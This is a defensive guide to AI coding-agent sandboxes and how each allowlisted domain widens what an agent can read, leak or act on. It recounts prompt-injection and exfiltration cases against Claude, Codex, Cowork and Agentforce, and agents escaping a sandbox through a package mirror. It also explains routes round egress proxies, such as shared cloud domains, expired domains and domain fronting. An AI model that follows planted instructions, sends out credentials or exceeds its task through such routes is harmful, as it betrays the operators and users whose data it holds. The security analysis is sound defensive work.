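# Adding domains to an AI agent's network allowlist: how exposure grows and how to judge each addition

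## Agent sandboxes and their domain lists

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on its own. It reads a project's files, writes code, runs commands, and uses their output to decide on the next step. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Copilot cloud agent (from GitHub) all work this way. The commands have whatever access the machine gives them, so developers often confine them to an agent sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network hosts the agent's code can touch. Something outside the model, usually the operating system, enforces those limits. Anthropic points out that the limits therefore hold whichever command the model picks, even one that does more than expected.

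A sandbox usually limits network access with an allowlist, a list of the only internet domains that the sandbox may contact. Each entry is either an exact host name, such as pypi.org, or a wildcard pattern, such as *.example.com, which matches many host names. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and a program called an egress proxy checks it against the list. Users add hosts when a task fails, and each added host is another place that the agent can read from, send data to or act on.

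### Why the agent needs a network, and what can go wrong

Almost every software project depends on packages, which are libraries that other people publish on public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Someone has to download them before the tests can run. The agent may also have to clone a second repository, pull a container image (a ready-made file system with a program installed in it), consult a library's documentation, or call the API of a service that the code uses. Anthropic's default domain list for its cloud sessions shows the range of these needs. As of July 2026, it had separate headings for version control, container registries, cloud platforms and Linux distributions, and it covered the package hosts of more than a dozen programming languages.

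The same connection can also leak data and let in unwanted material. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation page for the cloud version of Codex, lists the risks as prompt injection, the loss of code or secrets, malware or vulnerable code, and content under restrictive licences.

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in the user's request and the contents of a fetched page as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words it should obey. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains a short script, with a request to run it and share the output. Codex runs the script, which sends the project's latest commit to a server that a stranger controls. This is exfiltration, the movement of private data out of the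 sandbox to someone with no right to it, and it happens here without a break-in. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, highlighted this example in June 2025 and thought OpenAI was sensible to keep internet access off by default and offer a domain allowlist to people who turn it on.

The other threat is a misbehaving agent, which exceeds its task or permissions without an attacker's involvement. For example, it might upload a log file to a public site because that looked like a quick way to share it. GitHub warns in its documentation for Copilot cloud agent that both "surprising behavior" from the agent and malicious instructions given to it could lead to leaks of code or other sensitive information.

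An egress proxy cannot distinguish a tricked agent from an overeager one, and does not need to. It checks each requested host against the list and treats both agents the same, allowing hosts that are listed and refusing those that are not. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes a firewall for agents in automated build pipelines, accepts that its engineers cannot keep an agent from trying to reach the network, but they can make the attempt fail when the destination is not on the list.

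### The path of one request

Take an agent that runs a command to install a package from registry.npmjs.org. In the local version of Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in October 2026, the request goes as follows:

1. The install command tries to open a connection and finds no direct route. On Linux it runs in a network namespace of its own, a private network stack without any link to the real network. On macOS the system's Seatbelt framework blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
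2. The command turns to the proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. Claude Code has set environment variables that tell programs where to find it, and common tools such as npm, curl and git over HTTPS use them.
3. The proxy takes the host name from the request and compares it with two lists, the denied domains and the allowed ones. A match on the denied list means refusal in every mode.
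4. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses a name that leads only to the machine itself or to certain other local addresses, among them the one where cloud machines fetch data about themselves. Otherwise it opens a tunnel and passes the encrypted traffic along without decrypting it.
5. If the name is on neither list, the command stays in the sandbox and waits for a decision.

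In ordinary interactive use, the user decides at a prompt whether to allow an unlisted host. "Yes" opens the host for the rest of the session. "Yes, and don't ask again" writes a rule into the settings that keeps the host open in later sessions too. In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts each command needs, a second model reviews the command and hosts together, and any approval ends when the command finishes. A strict setting makes the proxy refuse every unlisted host without asking. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, connections to unlisted hosts go through unless the strict setting or an administrator's lock is on.

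Agent sandboxes have largely replaced prompts about commands with prompts about domains. Before the sandbox, Claude Code stopped for approval at most operations. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the change, blamed this for "approval fatigue", in which users click without reading. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in its internal use of the sandbox, but the post gives no method for that figure. A reduction is plausible because one answer about a package registry now covers every later command that uses it, which also means each answer matters more than it used to.

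GitHub's pipeline firewall runs without a user present to approve unlisted domains. Its proxy checks a blocklist first and the allowlist second, and answers everything else with the error code 403 ("Forbidden"). In Claude Code, a tool that ignores the proxy variables, as most database drivers do, gets no connection at all, even to an allowed host. GitHub's firewall redirects web traffic to the proxy in the operating system's kernel, so it also handles web requests from programs that ignore those variables. It drops other traffic, such as SSH.

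By default, both proxies allow or block a connection based only on the host name. They do not inspect which page a command requests or what data it sends, and code in the sandbox can sometimes give a false host name.

The domain list also covers only part of what the agent does. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tool that fetches web pages follows separate permission rules. Local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give the agent more tools, run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

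When the proxy blocks a host, Claude Code adds the host's name to the command's output, and the agent may propose running the command again without the sandbox. A user who refuses the host but then approves the retry grants far more access than allowing that one domain would have, because the second run has no network or file limits. Users can turn off these retries.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

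Anthropic concluded in 2025 that a sandbox must limit both file access and network access to be effective, and its documentation has repeated this since. If a sandbox limits files but leaves the network open, a tricked agent can take any secret it can read, such as an SSH key (a file that logs its holder into other machines), and send it anywhere. If the sandbox has a tight domain list but doesn't limit files, the agent can write to a shell startup file or to the agent program's own settings, then wait for something outside the sandbox to run or load what it wrote. This gives the agent the network access that the list blocked.

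Claude Code's defaults rely heavily on network restrictions. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands could write only to the working directory but could read the entire computer, apart from certain denied directories. The page listed the AWS credentials file and the SSH folder among the things they could read. The October 2026 version keeps this default and still warns that commands can read credential files. There is still no built-in list of credentials to block. Users now have more ways to protect credentials, but somebody has to configure each one. They can block reads of the whole home directory, deny access to single credential files, or mask a credential so that the command sees a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to permitted hosts.

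With default settings, the domain list may be the only thing that keeps an agent from sending a private key to the internet, so the risk of adding a domain depends on what the agent can read. A new entry adds little risk if the sandbox holds only one open-source repository, but much more if the agent runs on a laptop with cloud keys in the home folder.

Other products set different limits on the files and secrets an agent can reach. GitHub's firewall deliberately leaves file access unrestricted, and GitHub tells users to consider which secrets are on the machine. GitLab used Anthropic's published sandbox software to build a sandbox for agents on its code-hosting platform. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, it blocks the SSH folder and passes in only the environment variables that the agent and Git need. Codex cloud goes further with secrets, keeping them only while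 a setup script prepares the environment and removing them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Over the same period, Anthropic has become more cautious in describing its sandboxing. In the 2025 post, it promised that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". In its current documentation, which is the better basis for planning, it says that sandboxing reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary, and warns that a broad entry such as github.com can allow data exfiltration.

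### Where the products start

Claude Code's local sandbox starts with no allowed domains, the strictest possible list, and asks for approval the first time a domain is needed. The sandbox is off by default, so this helps only users who turn it on. Even then, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting forbids it.

The local version of Codex starts with the network off and asks for approval when a command needs it. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, turning the network on gives commands unrestricted access, and the proxy that applies a domain list is a separate feature that is also off by default. A user who wants to limit commands to listed domains has to turn on both the network and the proxy.

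Codex cloud works in two phases. First, a setup script with full internet access installs the packages the project is known to need. Then the agent runs offline. This order meets the most common need for network access before a model that could follow a planted instruction starts work. It is not enough when the agent finds halfway through that it needs another package, or when the tests call a live service. For such cases, the user can enable access and choose an empty list, a preset called "Common dependencies", or all domains. The user can add individual domains to the first two, and can also limit the kinds of request the agent may send.

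Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's cloud version, starts with a long list of allowed domains. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* called the starting level "Trusted". By November, Anthropic had renamed it "Limited", with a ticked box labelled "Allow package managers". That label is too narrow, because the box allows not only package registries but also *.amazonaws.com and *.googleapis.com, which are wildcards for the services of large cloud providers, and *.datadoghq.com, which belongs to a monitoring company.

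GitLab, by contrast, starts with a narrow list. Its sandbox always allows four kinds of destination: the machine itself, the host of the container, the user's own GitLab instance and the service that runs the agent. GitLab also offers a recommended list, which is off by default, and warns that the domains on it could be used to exfiltrate data. As with Claude Code, if the sandbox cannot start, the agent runs without it and without any network limit, unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory.

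GitHub takes a middle course with Copilot cloud agent, which can always reach the hosts it needs to work with GitHub and has a recommended list for dependencies switched on. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes the rules for its agentic workflows, which are automated jobs that an AI model carries out. They start with a small set of infrastructure domains, to which users can add single hosts or whole language ecosystems. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, has access options much like those of Codex. Kiro's *Internet Access* lists them as connections only, common dependencies, the open internet, or a custom list.

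Three of these companies publish their preset lists in full, and it is possible to count them.

| Preset list | Entries | On at the start? | Some of the broader entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Common dependencies" for Codex cloud, May 2026 | 71 | No | google.com, azure.com, microsoft.com |
| Anthropic, default list for cloud sessions, July 2026 | 202 | Yes | *.amazonaws.com, *.googleapis.com |
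| GitLab, recommended domains, November 2026 | 171 | No | *.s3.amazonaws.com, *.ubuntu.com |

The number of entries on a list is a poor guide to how much an agent can reach. Anthropic and GitLab each use twelve entries for host names under github.com and githubusercontent.com, while OpenAI lists only the two parent domains. Anthropic's single entry *.amazonaws.com covers everything Amazon's cloud serves under that name, while GitLab allows only Amazon's file storage and package service.

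Most of the "Common dependencies" list consists of Linux distribution sites, the main code hosts, and package registries such as pypi.org, crates.io and rubygems.org. It also includes google.com, azure.com, microsoft.com and oracle.com, presumably because Google, Microsoft and Oracle distribute developer tools. But those domains also serve a search engine, a cloud platform and many other services that no build requires.

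How much else the preset allows depends on whether an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and OpenAI's page for the cloud product does not make this clear. The list contains pythonhosted.org, although Python packages come from files.pythonhosted.org, which suggests that subdomains are covered. But it also contains both microsoft.com and mcr.microsoft.com, and the second entry would then be redundant. Operators should test this before relying on the preset.

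### A build fails

Whatever domains the list starts with, users typically add more after something fails. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". Anthropic advises users who get a host-not-allowed error to approve the host at the prompt or add it to the allowed domains. When the firewall blocks Copilot cloud agent, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where the agent proposes its changes.

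A sandboxed agent's network error can come from a program that ignores the proxy rather than from a domain missing from the allowlist. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Codex internet access not working*, one user couldn't reach an outside service's API because the network was unreachable. Another user got the same error after enabling access with the preset plus api.openai.com and allowing every kind of request. One reply attributed the first failure to a program that wasn't using the proxy. Anthropic describes the same symptom for Claude Code on Linux: a tool that ignores the proxy finds the network unreachable, whereas a tool that uses the proxy and requests an unlisted host gets a prompt or a 403. A user who responds to an unreachable network by adding domains will not fix the error, and the extra domains will stay on the list.

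Often, though, the diagnosis is right. An agent runs a test suite, the suite tries to download a component from a host nobody anticipated, and the proxy blocks the request. The output shows the host's name, which seems to belong to the tool. The user has other work to do and picks the prompt's option not to be asked again. The download then succeeds, and the tests run.

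## What one added host lets an agent do

The user in that example wanted one download, but the new entry lets any command the agent runs send any request to the host for as long as the entry stays on the list. In Claude Code, the user's answer also has an effect outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a permission rule for the built-in tool that fetches web pages, and the sandbox then takes the host from that rule. The same answer therefore lets shell commands contact the host and lets the fetching tool read its pages.

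Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how a leak in one of the company's products changed its engineers' view of allowlists. They had treated the list as a filter on destinations. They now think of each entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker may be able to use every function the listed domain offers.

One entry can grant four kinds of access:

- **Material coming in:** the agent can read text and run code that outsiders wrote.
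- **Data going out:** code in the sandbox can send private data to the host.
- **Actions with credentials:** the agent can change things on the service with any key or token it holds.
- **Onward reach:** the service may be able to contact further systems that the sandbox cannot contact directly.

### Material coming in

Security engineers have long checked programs by tracing untrusted input from where it enters (the source) to where it can do harm (the sink). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this analysis to agents. An attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Course slides from UT Austin list the shell, the file system and cloud APIs among the sinks because each can change or disclose something.

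Narrower definitions of "source" and "sink" are more useful for an allowlist. A source is an allowed host from which the agent can read text or code that an outsider wrote. A sink is an allowed host to which sandboxed code can send data that an outsider can later read. Many popular hosts are both sources and sinks.

Incoming code and incoming text cause different problems. A malicious package runs as a program, with whatever access the sandbox gives programs. A README, the introductory text file that comes with most projects, doesn't run, but a planted instruction in it can steer the agent once the model reads it. The usual checks on dependencies are pinning a version, verifying a signature and reviewing the source code. Anthropic points out that these checks address malicious code but miss prompt injection. A README that contains a planted instruction but no malware can pass a malware scan.

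Scanning the text for suspicious instructions is a limited defense. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks. One example from 2025 read like a colleague's email about a company restructuring and worked in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, a classifier between the agent and the outside world usually misses such attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

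Models have become better at resisting attacks. Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Attackers who could make and adapt 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant to a host where anyone can publish, because an outsider can keep posting new versions of an attack there, although the agent still has to come across them.

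Harmful instructions can also reach an agent without passing through an allowed host. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an exercise in which a colleague received an ordinary-looking email containing a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic ran it 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model's defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the leak. So even an operator who removes every host that could supply harmful instructions still has to consider whether the remaining hosts could receive stolen data.

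### Data going out

Whether a host is a sink depends on who can read what arrives there. Anyone can read a public repository on a public code host or download a published package from a package registry. PromptArmor, a security company that studies attacks on AI products, notes in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that anyone with a free account can publish on npm.

A service with private accounts can still leak data, because it usually accepts requests for accounts other than the operator's. An API key is a string of characters that tells the service which account a request belongs to. If a planted instruction gives the agent a stranger's key, the service stores the data the agent sends in the stranger's account, where the stranger can collect it later. The egress proxy passes the request because the host is on the allowlist, and the service handles it like any other customer's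 request.

PromptArmor extends this to any service that accepts authenticated writes, meaning uploads or changes made with a key or a login. Many ordinary business tools do, including those for file storage, issue tracking, chat and monitoring. For each one, an operator has to check whether the sandbox can distinguish its own key from someone else's, which is impossible if the proxy checks only host names.

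Blocking uploads makes it harder for an agent to send data out through an allowed host, but does not prevent it. OpenAI lets Codex cloud users restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the request types that programs normally use to read a page or get information about it. This stops ordinary uploads, but a request for a page can still carry data in its address, and PromptArmor warns that some online forms accept answers this way.

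A misbehaving agent can leak data through the operator's own account, without a stranger's key. If it posts a log to a public issue, anyone browsing the project can read any password in the log.

Leaks through allowed services are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call. An operator who approves hosts freely and relies on the logs to catch abuse would therefore miss many of these leaks.

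### Why a reputable owner does not settle the matter

People often approve a host because they trust the company behind it. That trust is a sensible reason to expect that the company won't attack them, but little reason to trust its other customers, who can publish on the same host and receive data there. Researchers have shown that data can leak this way through allowed services in products from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

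In Anthropic's case, the service was the company's own API, api.anthropic.com. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in October 2025 that a tricked Claude could send a user's data to another person's Anthropic account. He used Claude's code execution feature with its default network setting, which was called "Package managers only" even though its list of allowed domains began with api.anthropic.com.

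Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside its programme for security reports. On 30 October it reversed that decision, confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. Rehberger had argued that the problem was a security flaw in the default network settings, and had suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

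In January 2026, PromptArmor then demonstrated a leak through the same weakness in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explained that Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains to protect users against such leaks, but the list included Anthropic's API. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

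Anthropic could not remove the entry because Cowork needs the API. Its engineers instead put a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token. Anthropic had to do this inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one by any other API customer. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix.

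This fix protects one service, and Anthropic was well placed to build it because it controls both the sandbox and the API. An operator who adds another company's API to the allowlist in the local version of Claude Code gets no such check by default. As of October 2026, Anthropic offered an experimental option that lets the built-in proxy decrypt traffic to insert credentials, but the option does not filter the contents of requests.

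OpenAI, by contrast, closed a report about Codex as "Not Applicable" on 10 June 2025, the same day Rehberger submitted it. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, he showed that the "Common dependencies" preset let a tricked agent connect to a machine he controlled. The preset includes azure.com, and any Microsoft cloud customer can run a server under that domain.

Nearly a year later, PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) rated the preset a high risk and stated that Rehberger's attack still worked. It added that a published preset helps attackers plan. They know many users will have the same domains open, so a method that works through one domain works against all of those users.

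In September 2026, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its documentation on internet access, still listed azure.com in the "Common dependencies" preset. Internet access is off by default, and OpenAI warns of the risks on that page and suggests starting from a preset and narrowing it as needed. But a user could easily assume from the preset's name that its domains are useful only for fetching dependencies. Until OpenAI changes the list, a user who handles private code should choose the empty list and add single hosts.

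### Actions with the agent's credentials

Anyone can read a public web page, but most changes to a service require a credential, such as a token, a password or a login cookie. An agent's ability to change things on an allowed host therefore depends on its credentials. An agent that can reach github.com can read public projects without a token. With a token that permits writing, it can push code to the operator's repositories, and with an administrator's token, it may be able to delete them. The allowlist entry is the same in each case, so a proxy that checks only host names would allow all of these requests.

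Some of these actions affect people outside the organisation. If the agent holds a token for publishing packages, it can release a new version of the operator's library, and other people's build systems may install that version automatically. An agent with a cloud provider's key can start machines that cost money. A misbehaving agent might do either without a planted instruction, because it decides that its task calls for a release or a bigger machine.

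Narrower credentials reduce this risk without any change to the domain list. In Claude Code on the web, Anthropic gives the sandbox a limited credential for Git, the program that tracks changes to code. A proxy outside the sandbox verifies the credential, checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the task, and then attaches the real GitHub token. The agent can still reach GitHub, but a push to any other branch fails. Anthropic's engineers similarly say they can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to a live system.

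A new host can also put the credential itself at risk, even when Claude Code masks it with a placeholder. The user can name the hosts that may receive the real value. If the user names none, the proxy inserts it in requests to every host in the sandbox's allowed domains.

Suppose a user masks an npm token without naming any permitted hosts, and allows only the npm registry. Later, the user adds a library's documentation site to the allowlist. If a tricked agent puts the placeholder in a request to that site, the proxy replaces it with the real token, and whoever runs the site receives it, even though the site doesn't need a token and the user never decided to send one. Operators who use masking should name the permitted hosts for every credential before they add another domain to the allowlist.

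### Onward reach

An allowed service can contact other systems, which make up its onward reach. The sandbox's proxy checks traffic between the sandbox and the service, but it does not control the service's connections to those other systems.

Some services have features that contact other systems at a user's request, and an agent can use them without breaking into anything. A code host may run automated jobs on internet-connected machines when someone pushes a change. Some APIs will fetch material from the web for the caller, which is why Anthropic's fix for Cowork also blocks the request headers that would make its API do so.

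Other services contact outside systems only for their own purposes, but someone who takes over one of them can use the same connections. For example, a package mirror is an internal server that fetches public software packages and stores them for the sandbox. Operators set one up so that the sandbox does not have to contact public registries, which removes several sinks from the allowlist. But the mirror has to contact those registries itself, and unless its owner restricts it, it can contact the rest of the internet too.

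In July 2026, agents under test escaped their sandbox through a package mirror, the service the sandbox allowed them to contact, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirmed this in a technical report. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes from the incident that an allowlist gives a program "the reach of any destination it can take over".

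GitLab argues that people who write allowlists typically judge each entry by the data that could leave through it. A package mirror can seem safe by that test because it is internal and outsiders cannot normally read what it stores. The danger becomes visible only when someone also checks what the mirror can contact. An entry must pass both tests, and GitLab recommends that operators treat any internal service an untrusted program can contact as if it faced the internet.

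The same reasoning applies to services on a developer's own machine. On macOS, a Claude Code setting lets sandboxed commands connect to programs listening on the same computer. Anthropic warns that a local program that requires no login, such as a debugger, can then act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf. It also warns that access to the local connection that controls Docker, a program for running containers, is effectively access to the whole machine. Users might open these connections to fix a failed test, and a review of the domain list alone could miss them.

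How much onward reach matters depends on how easily the service could be taken over and what it can access. Taking over a service requires a flaw in it or a stolen password, and most coding tasks give an agent no reason to look for either. For a small project that uses a well-maintained public registry, a leak through an ordinary sink is the more likely problem. But such a leak can expose only the data the agent can read, while a captured service may expose systems that hold far more. A mirror on the company network that holds an administrator's password and has gone a year without updates deserves more suspicion than its location would suggest.

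### Five hosts compared

The table applies the four kinds of access to five common hosts. It assumes ordinary settings and a proxy that checks only host names.

| Host | Material coming in | Data going out | Actions with credentials | Onward reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public package registry | Code and text from anyone with an account | Anyone can read a published package | With a publishing token, releases in the operator's name | Limited for a public registry; potentially wide for an internal mirror |
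| Public code host | Code, issues and comments from anyone with an account | Anyone can read public repositories; outsiders can also use private ones | Pushes, comments and deletions, as far as the token allows | Automated jobs that run after a push |
| Office-document service | Documents and comments from anyone who can share or edit them | The owner of a form or document receives what others enter | Reading, changing and sharing the organisation's files | Scripts and add-ons that contact other services |
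| Model provider's API | Mostly model output, plus files and anything the API fetches | The holder of whichever account the key belongs to | Spending money; reading and storing files in the operator's account | Websites that the API can fetch |
| Static documentation site run by the operator | Text from the operator's own staff | Only the operator, through server logs | None | None in normal use |

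An operator who adds registry.npmjs.org so that an agent can install a library also gives the agent a way to send data out. A build needs almost nothing from this package registry except downloads, but the registry also accepts uploads. Removing the publishing token from the sandbox prevents releases in the operator's name, but a planted instruction could still supply an outsider's token.

A public code host combines the most risks, and agents often need one. Strangers write issues, comments and code there, and they can read what the agent posts. PromptArmor adds that a malicious program running in the sandbox can fetch new instructions from the code host. Docker's *Policies*, a documentation page for its agent sandboxes, warns that allowing github.com permits access to any content on the domain, including content from users. Yet the page's sample command for allowing package managers, just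 above that warning, includes github.com. This is reasonable, since many packages depend on files stored there, but a user who copies the command to install dependencies also gives the agent access to GitHub's other functions.

The company's name is particularly misleading for office documents. An organisation that keeps its files with Google might add docs.google.com so that the agent can read a specification. The same host serves Google Forms, where any Google user can create a form and receive the answers, even if they have nothing to do with the organisation. The specification itself is also a problem, because it may contain a supplier's comments or text pasted from an email.

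Allowing the sandbox to contact a model provider's API can expose data to the provider's other customers, even though the provider already sees the agent's prompts and code. In the Cowork leak, the operator had agreed to share data with Anthropic, but the data went to another of Anthropic's customers. Products that run the model outside the sandbox may not need the API on the allowlist. Where code in the sandbox must call the API, the proxy should accept only the operator's own token, as it now does in Cowork.

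The operator's documentation site is the easiest of the five to approve. It serves static pages, accepts no uploads and requires no login. A tricked agent could still put private data in a URL it requests, but the data would end up in the operator's own logs. This assumes that the operator controls the server and only staff can edit the pages. If the site accepts reader comments or builds pages from public contributions, it becomes a source of untrusted text.

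When a documentation site belongs to someone else, an outsider writes the text that the agent reads and can read the server's logs. The site may still look the same to the user as their own, with plain pages and no login. PromptArmor advises against allowlisting a little-known individual's personal website for an agent that handles sensitive data. That advice applies even to a single-page site.

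## When an entry covers more than the operator meant

An operator who adds a host usually has in mind a particular service run by a particular company. The proxy matches only names, so it can let the agent reach machines the operator has never heard of and people they never meant to deal with.

### How products match names

Whoever registers example.com can create any number of subdomains, such as api.example.com or forum.example.com, and run each on different machines for a different purpose. Depending on the product, an allowlist entry for example.com may also cover these subdomains.

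Suppose an operator adds example.com to the allowlist so that an agent can read a library's manual. In the local version of OpenAI's Codex, a plain name matches only that exact domain, so the agent can read the manual but can't reach any subdomains. In GitHub's agentic workflows, the same entry also covers every subdomain. If the site's owner has set up these hosts, the agent can also read forum.example.com, where strangers post, and send files to uploads.example.com.

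Wildcards vary as well. The table adds E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for running AI-generated code.

| Product | What example.com matches | What *.example.com matches | If an allow rule and a deny rule conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local version | That name only | Subdomains, but not example.com | Deny wins |
| GitHub agentic workflows | That name and all subdomains | That name and all subdomains | Deny wins |
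| E2B | That name only | Subdomains, but not example.com | Allow wins |

In Codex, `**.example.com` covers both the domain and its subdomains, and `*` alone covers every public host that no other rule denies. Coder, which makes software for hosting development environments, matches a plain name exactly, as Codex does. The firewall for Copilot cloud agent also applies a plain name to its subdomains. In GitHub's example, an entry for `packages.contoso.corp` also admits `prod.packages.contoso.corp`, but not `artifacts.contoso.corp`.

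Documentation is not always a reliable guide to what an entry covers. GitHub's page on network permissions gives raw.githubusercontent.com as an example of a subdomain that an entry for github.com automatically allows, but that host is not a subdomain of github.com. The agent can reach it anyway because GitHub allows both domains by default, but an operator who took the example literally would misjudge what other entries cover.

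GitHub's language groups can also cover more than an operator needs. Strict mode, which is on by default, warns an operator who lists pypi.org and recommends the group name "python" instead because group names are easier to maintain. GitHub does keep the groups up to date, but using one allows every host that GitHub puts in it, now or later. An operator who needs only one registry can reasonably ignore the warning.

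If an entry matches too little, a build fails and somebody looks into it, but if it matches too much, everything works and the operator may never find out. The remedy is to write exact names wherever the product supports them and to test each new entry against a subdomain that the proxy should refuse.

When an operator must allow a wildcard, deny rules can narrow it in products where they override allow rules, such as Claude Code. This helps only with hosts the operator already knows about, since the domain's owner can add new subdomains at any time. E2B's deny list does not accept domain names.

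### Domains that many customers share

A wildcard for a company's own domain usually leads to servers that the company runs, but customers choose many of the host names under a cloud provider's domain. Developers add *.amazonaws.com because an agent needs one storage bucket, or *.cloudapp.azure.com because it needs one virtual machine. PromptArmor warns that any AWS or Azure customer can register a resource under the same parent domain, so an outsider can get a host that the wildcard already covers. The outsider can then use that host to receive data from the agent, without needing access to the operator's cloud account or a flaw in the provider's systems.

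Rehberger's demonstration against Codex relied on this kind of sharing, through the preset's entry for azure.com. An operator who scans a list only for wildcards would miss that entry because it has no asterisk, but in a product where plain names include subdomains, a provider's parent domain is as broad as any wildcard.

PromptArmor recommends approving the exact host name of the bucket or machine. This works when the provider gives each customer a separate host name. Some services instead put all their customers on one host and separate them by URL path, so no host name entry is narrow enough. For such cases, Copilot cloud agent's firewall accepts a full URL. An entry for https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/ allows access to that folder and everything beneath it, over HTTPS only.

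Broad patterns can also send credentials to servers the operator didn't intend. E2B lets operators attach a credential to every HTTPS request whose host matches a pattern, without showing the credential to the sandbox. It accepts patterns as broad as *.com, and warns that the proxy will send the credential to every matching destination the sandbox contacts. With a pattern for a shared cloud domain, those destinations include other customers' servers. The host must also be on the allowlist, but that doesn't protect an operator who has used the same wildcard in both places.

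### Domains that change hands

Registrants hold a domain for a fixed term. If they fail to renew it, someone else can buy it, and every allowlist that contains the name then permits connections to the new owner's servers.

This happened to a domain that Salesforce trusted. In September 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. The planted instructions came in through Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns enquiries from a public web form into sales leads. Willison explained in *ForcedLeak* that the agent followed the instructions when an employee later asked it about such a lead. The agent collected the leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image in its reply. Loading the image would send the data to whoever ran the image's host.

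Salesforce's content security policy, which tells a web browser which domains a page may load material from, was meant to keep images from unknown hosts out of the agent's replies. But according to Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, the policy allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain that "had expired and become available for purchase". Anyone could therefore buy the domain and host images there that the policy would allow.

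Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to a timeline from Nudge Security. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and deployed a fix on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. For the fix, Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, released patches that stop Agentforce from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted URLs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* also advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions, which a patch would not remove.

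Salesforce's policy worked in the browser and an agent sandbox applies its list in a proxy, but both have the same weakness because they store a domain's name without recording who owned it when it was approved. Recovering the domain fixed only one entry. The new list of trusted URLs is stricter about where output can go, but it would still fail the same way if another domain on it expired unnoticed. Operators can reduce the risk by leaving out obscure domains, particularly ones that merely resemble a well-known company's name, and by rechecking the rest periodically.

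A stranger can gain control of a subdomain even while the main domain stays with its owner. A company might point shop.example.com at a server it rents from a cloud provider, then cancel the server and forget to delete the DNS record. If the provider lets another customer claim the released name, that customer controls what visitors to shop.example.com receive. This is called a subdomain takeover. An allowlist entry for *.example.com covers that host too, even if the operator didn't know it existed. An exact entry for docs.example.com avoids the problem unless the abandoned host is docs itself. Only the domain's owner can fully prevent the takeover, by deleting the record before giving up the server.

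### Names that the proxy cannot verify

Even when the right company owns the name, the request may not go where the name suggests. A program that opens an HTTPS connection through a proxy sends the host name to the proxy when it asks for a connection, and usually sends it again, in readable form, while setting up the encryption. It sends the name once more inside the encrypted request, where the receiving server uses it to decide which website to serve. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can check only the readable copies, which the program in the sandbox supplies.

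A program in the sandbox might try to give the name of an allowed host while connecting to a different machine. This fails if the proxy makes the connection itself, as Claude Code's does. E2B similarly routes web requests by name, regardless of the address the program used.

Domain fronting is harder to stop. The readable name belongs to an allowed host, but the encrypted request names a different one. This can work on content delivery networks, where many websites share the same addresses. The connection goes to the allowed host's real address, and the network may then pass the request to the site named inside the encryption. Some networks refuse requests whose names don't match, but the operator of a sandbox has no control over that.

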